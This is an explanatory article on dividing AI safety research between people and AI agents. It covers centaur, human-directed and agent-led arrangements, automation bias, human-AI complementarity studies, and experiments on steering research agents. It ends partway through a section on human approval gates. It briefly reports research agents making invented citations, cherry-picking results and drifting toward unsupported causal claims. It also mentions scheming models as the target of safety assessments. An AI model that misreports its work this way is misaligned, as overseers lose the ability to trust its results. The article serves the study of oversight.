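# How people and AI agents divide the work in automated AI safety research

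## What are the main ways to divide safety research between people and AI agents?

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Most of the daily work is experimental. Researchers write tests for dishonest or dangerous behaviour, attack a model to find its weak points, look inside it for signs of what it is computing, and try training methods that might improve it. Other work is conceptual, such as arguing about what researchers can infer about a much stronger model from a test on today's. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* and thinks it matters for automation. He sees the experimental work as similar to normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He thinks conceptual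 work is harder to check, because the main way to evaluate it is for people to think it over.

AI systems now do a growing share of this work as research agents. A research agent is a language model with access to tools (a code editor, a terminal, web search, other models) that is given a goal and then repeatedly takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, without a person prompting each step. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, counts a system as an autonomous research agent if it chooses its own next action within at least one stage of the research. The survey excludes systems that need a person to prompt every step.

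### One small study, step by step

Sycophancy is the habit some language models have of agreeing with a user's false belief. Here is how a researcher might study it.

1. Choosing the question. She wants to know whether a model gives up a correct answer once a user states a wrong one. She could have picked flattery of bad essays instead.
2. Choosing the measure. She settles on a flip rate: of the questions the model gets right when nobody leans on it, the fraction where it switches to the user's wrong answer. Suppose it gets 400 of 500 questions right and then flips on 60 of those 400. The flip rate is 60/400, or 15%. Dividing by all 500 would give 12% from the same replies.
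3. Designing the experiment. She picks the topics and how sure the imaginary user sounds. A model's answers also vary from run to run, so she puts each plain question twice, to see how many answers change with no pressure at all.
4. Coding. A script sends the questions, stores the replies and grades them.
5. Running. The model works through the questions while someone watches for failed calls and cut-off replies.
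6. Analysing. She computes the rate and its margin of error, compares it with the no-pressure runs, and reads some of the replies.
7. Writing up. She decides which numbers go at the top and which failed variants to mention.
8. Drawing a conclusion about safety. A 15% flip rate is a fact about quiz questions. Would the same model tell a patient that a wrong dose is fine? She has to say how far the quiz bears on that.

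Mistakes can enter anywhere in this list, and some are mundane. Suppose the grading script marks a reply as a flip whenever it contains the user's wrong answer. If the user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model replies that Sydney is the largest city but the capital is Canberra, the script counts that reply as a flip. The flip rate comes out too high, and nothing in the final chart looks odd.

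The last step also involves combining evidence from many studies. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the end product of an alignment programme as an overall safety assessment, which uses many pieces of evidence to judge how likely an AI system is to be safe. The paper's own version is narrower, a calibrated probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). The flip rate would be one small input to such a judgement, alongside hundreds of other results.

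### Three arrangements

Three questions are enough to tell the main arrangements apart. Who sets the direction? Who does each step? When does a person look?

In centaur work, a person and an AI work through one project together, step by step, and the person does part of the work herself. She sets the direction, often while discussing it with the AI, and checks the work continuously because she does part of the next step. In the sycophancy study, she drafts fifty questions, has the AI draft two hundred more, and throws out the ambiguous ones. The AI writes the grading script. She tries it on ten replies and, if any of them shows the Sydney problem, runs into it before the real run starts.

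In human-directed work, a person chooses the question and makes the decisions at set points, and agents carry out the steps in between. For example, a researcher writes a one-page brief with the question, the measure and the comparison she wants. An agent proposes three designs and she picks one. The agent then codes, runs and analyses the experiment while she does something else. She reviews the results, decides whether they justify a second round, and draws the safety conclusion herself.

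In agent-led work, agents choose the methods, run the experiments and report the results, and people check some of the output afterwards. Somebody still has to supply a goal, but it can be as loose as "find out how sycophantic this model is and what reduces it". The agents might come up with the flip rate as their measure, or something quite different. They might run twelve experiments and write a report on each, with a conclusion. The researcher then does a spot check, which is a close review of a sample. She picks two of the twelve reports and traces their conclusions back to the model's raw replies.

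| | Centaur work | Human-directed work | Agent-led work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Person, with AI suggestions | Person | Agents, within a broad goal |
| Measure | Both | Person | Agents |
| Design | Both | Agents propose, person picks | Agents |
| Coding | AI drafts, person tests | Agents | Agents |
| Running | Either | Agents | Agents |
| Analysis | Both | Agents, then person reviews | Agents |
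| Writing up | Both | Agents draft, person edits | Agents |
| Safety conclusion | Person | Person | Agents propose |
| When a person looks | Throughout | At set points | Afterwards, at a sample |

*Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a research agenda for keeping people involved in agents' work, lists several options for when people can check that work: at the points where the research branches, at regular intervals, or continuously. It objects to having people review the work only after it is finished, when they can no longer steer it. How much this matters depends on the project. If the goal is to push the flip rate below 5% without lowering accuracy, the researcher can test whether the agents reached it, and the agenda calls such work destination-focused. If the goal is to find out why the model flatters people at all, the researcher has a direction but no end state to test. They then need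 to know which paths the agents took, which they dropped and which they never tried, and an uncaught early mistake can spoil all the work that builds on it.

Saying who does each step is also harder than a table suggests. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long split automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and specifying the action. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) applies this model and concludes that generative AI automates all four at once. If our researcher "does the analysis" from an AI's summary of the replies, she still makes the decision, but the AI has already gathered the information and done most of the analysis.

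Real projects mix the arrangements. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, describes how the work there changed during 2025. In January, people still wrote most of the research code by hand. By the end of the year, Anthropic's model Claude was writing almost all of it. Claude could also run standard workflows, such as evaluations, mostly by itself, and it read most of the transcripts. Leike suspects that research taste may turn out to be the bottleneck. In the same week, a team like that might do centaur work to choose a question, human-directed work on the main experiment and agent-led work on routine tests.

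The division of work may also change over time. Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage in which people set the targets and assemble the overall safety assessment, while agents optimise, build test environments and monitor outputs. In a later stage, agents also propose new measures and whole research directions, and increasingly assemble the assessment. That leaves people to evaluate outputs and allocate resources, much as a funding body does.

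The division of work can change without anyone planning it. If a researcher approves every checkpoint without opening the results, the work is agent-led in practice, even if the project plan calls it something else, and no one is spot-checking the results.

### Where the word "centaur" comes from

The word comes from chess. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, world champion Garry Kasparov proposed a format in which people and computers would play as partners (Internet Chess Club, 2025). He called it advanced chess. The first match took place in León, Spain, in June 1998. Over six games, Kasparov used Fritz 5 and his opponent, Veselin Topalov, used ChessBase 7.0, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*. Each player explored candidate moves on the computer before choosing one.

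There is little evidence that Kasparov also coined "centaur", though writers often credit him with it. O'Toole (2026), in *centaur / reverse centaur*, a thread on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, found players using the word in an online chess group in December 2001. One player had to explain to another that a centaur has a man's head and torso on a horse's body, so the word meant man and machine operating as one. The exchange suggests the word was already in circulation. The same thread traces "reverse centaur", an arrangement in which people assist the machine, to 2021 or earlier.

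KMWorld's *From computer to centaur*, a 2015 trade article, extended the chess idea of the centaur to knowledge workers. The term reached a much wider audience in 2023 through a study of management consultants using ChatGPT. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, introduced the study in a post called *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*. As quoted in *A Pivotal Moment in Management Consulting* (2023), the study described centaurs as dividing tasks between themselves and the AI and delegating some of them, and cyborgs as integrating their whole workflow with it.

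*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a later paper with tighter definitions, which sorts consultants by who decides what to do and who decides how to do it. A centaur makes both decisions and uses the AI for selected support, such as looking up a formula. A cyborg decides what to do but often lets the AI decide how to do it. A self-automator hands almost the whole task to the AI, according to Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*.

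"Centaur" has a narrower meaning in this office setting than in chess, where Kasparov's engine did much more than look up formulas. The broader chess meaning fits research better, and it covers both the centaurs and the cyborgs among the consultants. Self-automation is closer to agent-led work that nobody checks afterwards.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Some steps of the sycophancy study are much easier to hand over to AI agents than others. The usual explanation is that some tasks are crisp and others are fuzzy, which Bowkis and colleagues treat as two ends of a spectrum. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and competent experts may disagree.

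Writing the code that computes the flip rate is a crisp task, because the code can be tested on twenty replies that people have already graded, and it either gives the right number or doesn't. Interpreting a change in the flip rate is a fuzzy task. If a new training method cuts the rate from 15% to 5%, the model may have become more honest, or it may only have learned to resist this style of quiz. Two good researchers can look at the same replies and disagree about which happened.

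Coding and running experiments are roughly at the crisp end, while choosing the question and the measure and drawing the safety conclusion are at the fuzzy end. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that work that looks crisp is full of small judgement calls. In automated red teaming, for example, an agent attacks a model to find bad behaviour, and it has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results. The Sydney bug also involved a judgement call of this kind, because somebody had to decide what counts as agreeing.

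Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule. The worrying fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Crisp tasks can also be expensive to check. Rerunning a month-long experiment is a clear test, but few people will pay for it. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* compares sorting all tasks into easy and hard to verify with sorting all birds into ravens and non-ravens. The comparison is about right, because hard-to-verify tasks differ so much from one another.

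Another difficulty in safety research is that some failures are too dangerous to learn from by trial and error. In a sycophancy quiz, a model that changes its answer about the capital of Australia harms nobody, so the researcher can measure the behaviour directly and try again. But no one can release a dangerous superhuman system, observe the catastrophe and then correct the training. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, suggests that this lack of safe feedback may be part of what makes a task fuzzy.

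### Errors, automation bias and verified share

Researchers can easily compare these arrangements by speed, but speed doesn't show whether the results are right. They can judge that by three other outcomes.

One measure is error, counted both before review (errors made) and after it (surviving errors). A team can make fewer errors than another and still publish more of them. If one team makes 20 errors and its reviewers catch 15, while another makes 8 and its reviewers catch 2, the second team publishes 6 errors and the first publishes 5. Both counts work best on crisp tasks. On fuzzy tasks, experts may disagree about whether something is an error at all, so the counts depend on who did the judging.

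Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. A researcher accepts output when the agent reports a flip rate of 15% and she copies it into her paper without checking. She accepts silence, which is easier to overlook, when the agent flags no grading problems and she never opens the replies, so she misses the Sydney bug. She might also have missed the bug in a colleague's script, so not every missed error is automation bias. To tell whether automation bias is the cause, an experimenter has to compare how often people catch the same fault with and without the system's answer in front of them.

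Verified share is the fraction of claims in a body of work that a person has checked against the underlying evidence. If the sycophancy paper makes 20 claims and the researcher has traced 5 of them back to the replies and the code, the verified share is 25%. Reading the paper and finding it plausible does not raise it. She needs the trace, the full record of the agent's actions, code, data and intermediate results, because the finished text can look fine even when the evidence is flawed. Ding and colleagues list some of the ways this happens: a weak baseline, a run that nobody can reproduce, an invented citation, and a result picked afterwards from many attempts.

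A weakness of the verified share is that it counts every claim equally. A researcher could check 19 claims about quiz questions, skip the one about patients, and report a verified share of 95%. The claim she skipped is also the fuzzy one, so the evidence might not have settled it even if she had checked it carefully.

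## Do people working side by side with AI make fewer errors?

People working with an AI usually make fewer errors than they would alone, but often more than the AI would alone. Both findings come almost entirely from experiments outside safety research, on image labelling, medical decisions, consulting and software. The second finding depends heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task to begin with.

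### How a pair can beat both of its members

A person and an AI can do better together than either would alone only if they make different mistakes and the person knows whose answer to trust when they disagree. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, take the point about trust from experiments by Bansal and colleagues and apply it to researchers who delegate work to agents.

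Suppose the researcher in the sycophancy study and an AI each grade the same 100 replies as "flip" or "no flip", without seeing each other's grades. She gets 80 right and the AI gets 85. There are only two possible grades, so whenever they disagree, one of them is right. The pair's score is the number of replies that both graded correctly plus the number of disagreements that she settles correctly.

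| | Mostly different mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 79 |
| Only the researcher right | 10 | 1 |
| Only the AI right | 15 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 14 |
| Pair's score if she settles 80% of disagreements correctly | 90 | 84.6 |

If she and the AI make mostly different mistakes, they disagree on 25 replies. She settles 20 of those correctly, and the pair scores 90, better than either alone. If she had tossed a coin each time, the pair would have scored about 82 or 83, less than the AI alone. The pair beats the AI alone only if she settles more than 15 of the 25 correctly.

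If she and the AI make mostly the same mistakes, but each is as accurate as before and she is just as good at settling disagreements, the pair still does slightly worse than the AI alone. They disagree on only 7 replies, and the AI is right on 6 of them. They never discuss the 14 replies they both got wrong, because they agree on them.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people working with an AI were more accurate than the AI alone on one task but less accurate on another. Participants saw each item together with the AI's prediction, and sometimes a note on how accurate the AI was on items of that type. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same in both tasks. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people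 with the AI 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong, so people who struggle to spot fake reviews would also struggle to spot the AI's mistakes about them.

### What happens on average

Those two tasks come from a much larger collection, in which Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed every result as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. This puts a test of doctors and a test of students on a common scale. A negative value means the pair did worse than whatever it was compared with.

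| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, on tasks of choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, on tasks of creating something | +0.19 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

The gap between decision tasks and creation tasks is statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks is not. The 95% interval for that gain, based on only 34 results, runs from −0.09 to 0.48. Research involves both kinds of task. For example, grading a reply as a flip is a decision, and drafting the quiz questions is creation. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work suits a human-AI pair because it combines a part that needs insight with a lot of routine work, which the AI can do.

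These results only partly describe centaur work, where the person does some of the steps herself. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person then made the final decision, so both of them did the whole task. Only three of the experiments divided the subtasks between person and AI in advance, which is the arrangement most like sensible centaur work. Those pairs gained on average (g = 0.22), but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a sizeable loss or a large gain.

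Having the AI explain itself or state its confidence made no significant difference on average, though many designers had hoped it would help people judge the AI better. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same 74 papers, offers a possible reason. Most of the experiments never told participants whether they had been right, so participants had no way to learn when the AI was reliable. Studies that did give this feedback showed somewhat better results for the pair. Explanations were associated with gains in studies that gave feedback and with losses in studies that didn't. These are comparisons between studies, so other differences between them may explain the pattern. If the pattern holds, it matters for safety research, where a researcher finds out within minutes whether a script runs but may never find out whether her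 safety conclusion was right.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that these experiments predate frontier language models and that most used systems that sort items into categories. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated and self-updating successor from the same research team, gives no sign that modern chatbots make better partners. Across 1,955 results, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the pair fell short of its better member by 0.35. The interval, from −0.52 to −0.18, overlaps the earlier one, so it isn't clear that pairs have become worse either. Results also differed greatly between studies. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* cites a review with similar findings in healthcare, where AI often improved clinicians' performance but strong complementarity was rare.

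### A comparison on safety questions

The closest thing to a test of this within safety research is *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which covers 3,957 questions from safety-related tests. Committees of human raters answered them without help or with one of two kinds of AI help. Top-N gave raters candidate answers from a model, while ISD broke a question into subtasks, most of which the AI had already filled in.

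Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Top-N and 64.5% with ISD. But on questions that the model got right, the raters' accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Top-N and 11.5 points with ISD. On questions that the model got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Top-N, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with ISD. The raters' mistakes became more like the model's, a shift from the left-hand column of the grading example towards the right-hand one.

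One set of questions asked raters to judge whether an agent's plan was safe. Without help, they correctly judged about 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans. With help, they correctly judged about 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the method, although they did better on the safe plans. If the raters' job is to catch the model's mistakes, doing better on safe plans does little to make up for missing more of the unsafe ones.

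Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on one test, but Top-N lowered it by 26.3 points on another. The comparison is observational, so it can't establish that the help caused these changes, and the raters were answering set questions rather than doing research. A randomised trial comparing people alone, agents alone and the two together on whole safety projects would be much stronger evidence, but there doesn't seem to be one yet.

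### The consultants

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, is the study that made office centaurs famous. It circulated as a working paper in September 2023 and appeared in a journal in March 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to prompt it. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who had it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their work as better.

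The team chose one more task because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants had to recommend a brand strategy using a spreadsheet and a set of interview notes. GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed a crucial clue in the interviews. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that 84.5% of consultants working without AI got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received brief training in prompting.

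The "jagged frontier" of the title is the uneven line between what AI can and can't do. Two tasks can look equally hard to a consultant and fall on opposite sides of it, so it's hard for her to know when to trust the AI. The percentages are out of date, since GPT-4 dates from 2023 and a current model might well find the clue. The trial also had no group in which GPT-4 worked alone, so it compares assisted people only with unassisted ones.

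Steven Randazzo and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, then recorded nearly 5,000 exchanges between 244 consultants and GPT-4 on a similar brand case to see how they used the AI. According to the summary in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026), 60% worked as cyborgs, 14% as centaurs in the narrow office sense, and 27% as self-automators. The centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Their memos were about as persuasive as the cyborgs' memos, and the self-automators' memos were less persuasive.

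Many of the cyborgs checked the AI's work by asking it to validate its own answers, but its confident justifications sometimes persuaded them to accept a wrong one. A pair needs members who make different mistakes, and asking the same system twice doesn't provide that. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 44% of the self-automators accepted the output without changing a word.

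The consultants chose their own working styles, and stronger analysts may have been more inclined to do the analysis themselves, as centaurs do. Only about 34 of the 244 consultants were centaurs. The study is a good description of how people use a chatbot when nobody tells them how, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if managers told everyone to work like a centaur.

### Developers who felt faster

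Software development is closer to the daily work of a safety researcher, and the best-known trial in that field measured how long tasks took. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran the trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in large projects that they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. Most who used AI did so through the code editor Cursor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

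AI increased the time the developers took by 19%. Before they started, they had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had forecast larger reductions than the developers did.

Newer tools have probably reversed the slowdown. In a follow-up trial that METR (2026) began in August 2025, tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero. The true savings may be larger, because some developers no longer wanted to take part if it meant doing half their tasks without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several agents at once struggled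 to say how long each task had taken. In a progress report, METR (2026) interprets the data as a sign that recent models materially speed developers up, but calls this type of trial unreliable now.

People may still overestimate how much AI speeds them up. In another METR survey (2026), of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The same respondents said AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. METR staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

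None of this evidence counts errors. The projects in the 2025 trial had strict reviewers, so bad code rarely got through in either condition, and any quality problems would have shown up mainly as extra time. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a review of 48 studies, includes a more direct result from one study, in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and felt more confident about it. If a safety researcher asks her team whether AI is improving its work, the answers are likely to be enthusiastic, but they are weak evidence that it is.

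### Does doing part of the work keep a person able to judge it?

A common defence of centaur work is that it keeps people in practice, so that a researcher who reads replies and fixes grading scripts can recognise a bad script. Feng and Liu describe mechanical work as part of how researchers develop the intuition their creative work depends on. In *From learning-by-doing to doing-without-learning*, Varone, Bolici and Crowston (2026) worry about the loss of such learning in workplaces generally. They argue that AI improves short-term performance while changing the mental activities through which people used to build expertise.

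The consultants' own accounts fit this. The centaurs deepened their knowledge of the business problem, often by asking the AI for a method and then doing the calculation themselves. The self-automators learned little. The cyborgs did plenty of the work, but reports differ on what they learned. Candelon and colleagues say that the cyborgs kept up their business expertise, while Walsh reports that they gained little of it and mostly got better at using AI. Both could be true, since keeping a skill is different from improving it. But this evidence relies on what the consultants said in interviews, and they had chosen their own way of working.

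A proper test measures what people can still do after the AI is taken away. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran one with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an ordinary chat version did 48% better in the practice sessions but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. Another group had a version that gave teacher-designed hints but not full answers. They did far better in practice and scored about the same in the exam as students who had never had AI.

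How much a person learns seems to depend on whether she does the part of the work that requires thinking. The students with the chat version worked on the problems and typed the questions, but they still learned less. In the sycophancy study, a person would probably learn more by grading fifty replies before seeing the AI's grades than by skimming two hundred that the AI has already graded. Grading first would also keep her mistakes independent of the AI's.

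These students were learning a skill that a safety researcher with ten years of experience already has and might lose slowly, or hardly at all. The worry applies more directly to junior researchers, who could spend their first years supervising work they have never done.

### Will the advantage last as models improve?

In 1998, Kasparov beat Topalov 4–0 at chess without computer assistance. A month later in León, they drew 3–3 when both used computers. The computers had largely removed the difference between the two players, much as GPT-4 helped the weaker half of the consultants more (a 31% improvement) than the stronger half (11%).

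The centaur's reputation comes from a 2005 online tournament that any mixture of people and computers could enter. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with ordinary computers, beating teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their process, meaning their skill at running several engines and comparing the results. In the terms of the grading example, they were very good at settling disagreements.

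That advantage has been hard to see in recent years. Engines are now so much stronger than any person that overruling one is usually a mistake. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult engines, almost every game ends in a draw. This leaves very little room for a better human partner to make a visible difference, though it doesn't prove that people contribute nothing, since both sides have a person and an engine.

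The grading example shows why this happens. Suppose the AI improves until it grades 95 of the 100 replies correctly, while the researcher still gets 80. She alone is right about 3 replies, the AI alone is right about 18, and both are wrong about 2. She can therefore add at most 3 correct grades to the AI's 95. To add even one, she has to settle at least 19 of their 21 disagreements correctly, and in 18 of the 21 the correct choice is to accept the AI's grade. Vaccaro and colleagues' averages fit this pattern, with gains where the person was stronger and losses where the AI was.

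Some safety work may already have reached this stage. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that agents' best methods beat ideas from experienced human researchers on tasks with a score to improve. It suggests that such agents may not need research guidance from people. Like chess, these crisp tasks have a fixed goal, quick results, and an outcome everyone agrees on.

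The chess analogy is much weaker for fuzzy tasks. Chess players knew that engines had overtaken them because they kept losing. A researcher will have no comparable record to show her when an AI has become better than she is at choosing a question, or at judging whether results from a quiz about capital cities apply to medical advice. She might keep overruling the AI for years after she should have stopped, or start deferring to it far too early, and she would have no clear losses to alert her to either mistake.

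## What does a person add by directing the agents?

A person who directs agents hands most of the steps to them but still decides what to do between steps. In the sycophancy study, she would no longer write quiz questions or repair the grading script, but she would still decide what to find out next once the first flip rate came in. A few experiments have compared projects with and without this kind of direction. Human checkpoints seem to stop many bad results. Whether human direction makes the good results better is much less clear, and the two most relevant comparisons seem at first to disagree.

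### One project, round by round

DiscoveryAgent is a research system for long computational projects, built so that a scientist can direct the work without watching every step. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe the work as a series of rounds, each testing one hypothesis.

1. A director agent receives the hypothesis and breaks it into queries, which are tasks for other agents. Most queries go to a coding agent that loads data, runs statistical tests and fits models. A few go to agents that search the web or a specialist database.
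2. Each query comes back as a short report, which the director uses to choose the next one. A reviewer agent criticises the work at intervals. The round ends when the director judges that it has tested the hypothesis enough, or when it reaches a cap, usually of ten or 25 queries.
3. The system merges the round's report into a running summary of everything found so far, and saves the full trace.
4. Another agent reads the summary and proposes several hypotheses for the next round, each with a justification and a plan.
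5. The scientist inspects the record. She can read the reports and the code herself, or question an audit agent that can search the whole trace but can't alter it.
6. She accepts one of the proposals, edits it, sends it back for revision or writes her own. She can add standing instructions, such as a ban on causal language. The next round then begins.

The system can also run autonomously. In that mode the agents' own proposal goes straight to the director and nobody intervenes.

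One of the projects began with an instruction to find something economically interesting in the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau. An economist who specialises in insurance markets chose the hypotheses. An early round compared six states and found that the share of income homeowners spent on insurance was about twice as high in Louisiana and Florida as in Minnesota or Ohio. By the last round the project had narrowed to Florida, where the median premium rose from $1,400 in 2018 to $2,200 in 2023. The project took seven rounds and 160 queries, so the economist could choose a direction six times, or about once every 27 queries.

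Those six occasions took considerable effort because the agents kept drifting towards claims about what had caused the rise, which a descriptive survey can't support, and the economist had to correct them between rounds. A computational biologist who directed another of the projects compared the job to supervising an early-stage graduate student. The agents carried out well-defined analyses competently, but their hypotheses often needed heavy editing before they addressed a meaningful biological question.

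### Does steering improve the result?

The projects with experts had no autonomous run for comparison, so they can't show what the expert added. To measure that, Queen and colleagues used a scored task in which agents had to build a program that predicts how swapping one amino acid for another changes a protein's function. The test covered 217 assays, each a set of laboratory measurements of many such mutations in a protein. The score on each assay is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the program puts the mutations in the same order as the laboratory measurements do and about 0 if it orders them at random. The agents were not supposed to see the test mutations.

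| | Steered run | Autonomous run |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the hypotheses | A machine learning scientist with experience of proteins | The agents |
| Model that wrote the code | Claude Opus 4.6 for eight rounds, then Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Final program | Learns from the measured effects of mutations | Combines scores from existing models |
| Median correlation | 0.551 | 0.531 |
| Rank among 113 methods | 2nd | 3rd |

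The steered program did better on 134 of the 217 assays (62%), plausibly because the scientist pushed the agents towards modelling the effects of mutations directly. The resulting program could learn how several features of a mutation interact, while the autonomous program mostly weighted scores that other models had already produced. The autonomous program was more competitive on proteins with many known relatives to compare.

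But this comparison involves only one expert and one run of each kind. The difference between the two programs is statistically significant (p = 0.0006), so it is unlikely to be due to which assays happened to be in the test. This doesn't show whether a second steered run would beat a second autonomous one. Agents given the same task twice can take quite different approaches, and a different expert might have steered them to a worse result.

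A stronger model wrote the code for most of the steered run, and the two runs had different research budgets, so Queen and colleagues don't attribute the difference in results to steering alone. Their results suggest how much the choice of model could matter. A simpler coding agent on the same task scored 0.530 with Opus and 0.505 with Sonnet. That difference is larger than the one between the steered and autonomous runs, though it was not statistically significant.

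Schmidgall and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with an earlier system, Agent Laboratory. They ran it in an autonomous mode and in a co-pilot mode, where a person gave feedback at each stage, from the literature review to the final report. They found that the feedback improved the overall quality of the papers, although the papers still fell short of what a leading machine learning conference accepts. The system used models from 2024, which made mistakes that newer models may not make, so the size of that improvement is not a reliable estimate of how much feedback would help today.

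### A starting idea, given once

The best evidence from safety research supports a different answer. It comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), an Anthropic Fellows Program study in which agents tried to train known faults, such as sycophancy and deception, out of small language models. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

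To see whether human direction helped, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each of whom had at least a year's experience in technical safety work and had written a paper on one of the faults. They started 30 runs from one idea each. The agents had to carry out the idea faithfully before improving on it, and could abandon it after a fair try if something else clearly worked better. In another 30 runs, on the same seven faults and models, the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores. It also didn't help to give five agents working on the same fault five different human ideas, which might have led them to search more widely.

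The agents in every run could read a survey of published methods, so even those not given a researcher's idea had many human ideas to draw on. The result therefore doesn't show that human ideas are useless to agents. Chen and colleagues also make this point, and they describe the test more narrowly, as a comparison of who sets the direction.

The researchers also wrote their ideas without seeing any results and could not revise them. For three of the seven faults, no human idea reduced the fault without damaging the model's general abilities. If runs that started from such ideas still did about as well as the others, the starting point probably stops mattering after enough attempts.

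### Can both results be right?

One difference is when the person steps in. The researchers in Chen and colleagues' study contributed once, before there were any results. The protein scientist intervened in ten rounds and could read the agents' latest findings before choosing what they should try next. A starting idea reflects only what the researcher knew at the beginning, but an agent that has scored dozens of its own attempts has better information about that particular problem.

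Another difference might be the type of question. Agents can easily learn from a fixed score that a direction is bad, but the agents in the economics project could not have learned from any score that Florida was worth a closer look, or that they should stop writing about causes.

That can't explain why these two comparisons came out differently, though, because protein prediction has a fixed score too. Direction may still matter more on open questions, but the evidence is anecdotal. In the biology project, the agents and the biologist arrived at a hypothesis about "relay genes", which are regulated by many genes and in turn affect many others. Queen and colleagues later asked a coding agent for 100 hypotheses about the same data. Only one combined the same two properties, and it made a prediction that the project's analyses didn't support. So working through the data round by round produced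 a hypothesis that brainstorming hadn't. But the agents did most of that work and proposed the relay gene hypothesis themselves, so it's hard to say how much credit the biologist deserves.

The results may also not conflict. The protein result is a small gain that might be due to a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues found no clear gain. A better experiment would keep the model and budget the same, repeat each arrangement many times with different experts, and vary only how often the expert steers: never, once at the start, or after every round. It would need at least one open question, with judges who don't know which arrangement produced which answer.

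### What happens when a person can stop the project?

Direction can also mean stopping a project. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested this in social science with a system that takes a dataset, proposes a question, designs an analysis, runs it and drafts a paper. A person makes the decision at three gates: whether the question is worth pursuing, whether the design could show cause and effect (which social scientists call identification), and whether to publish.

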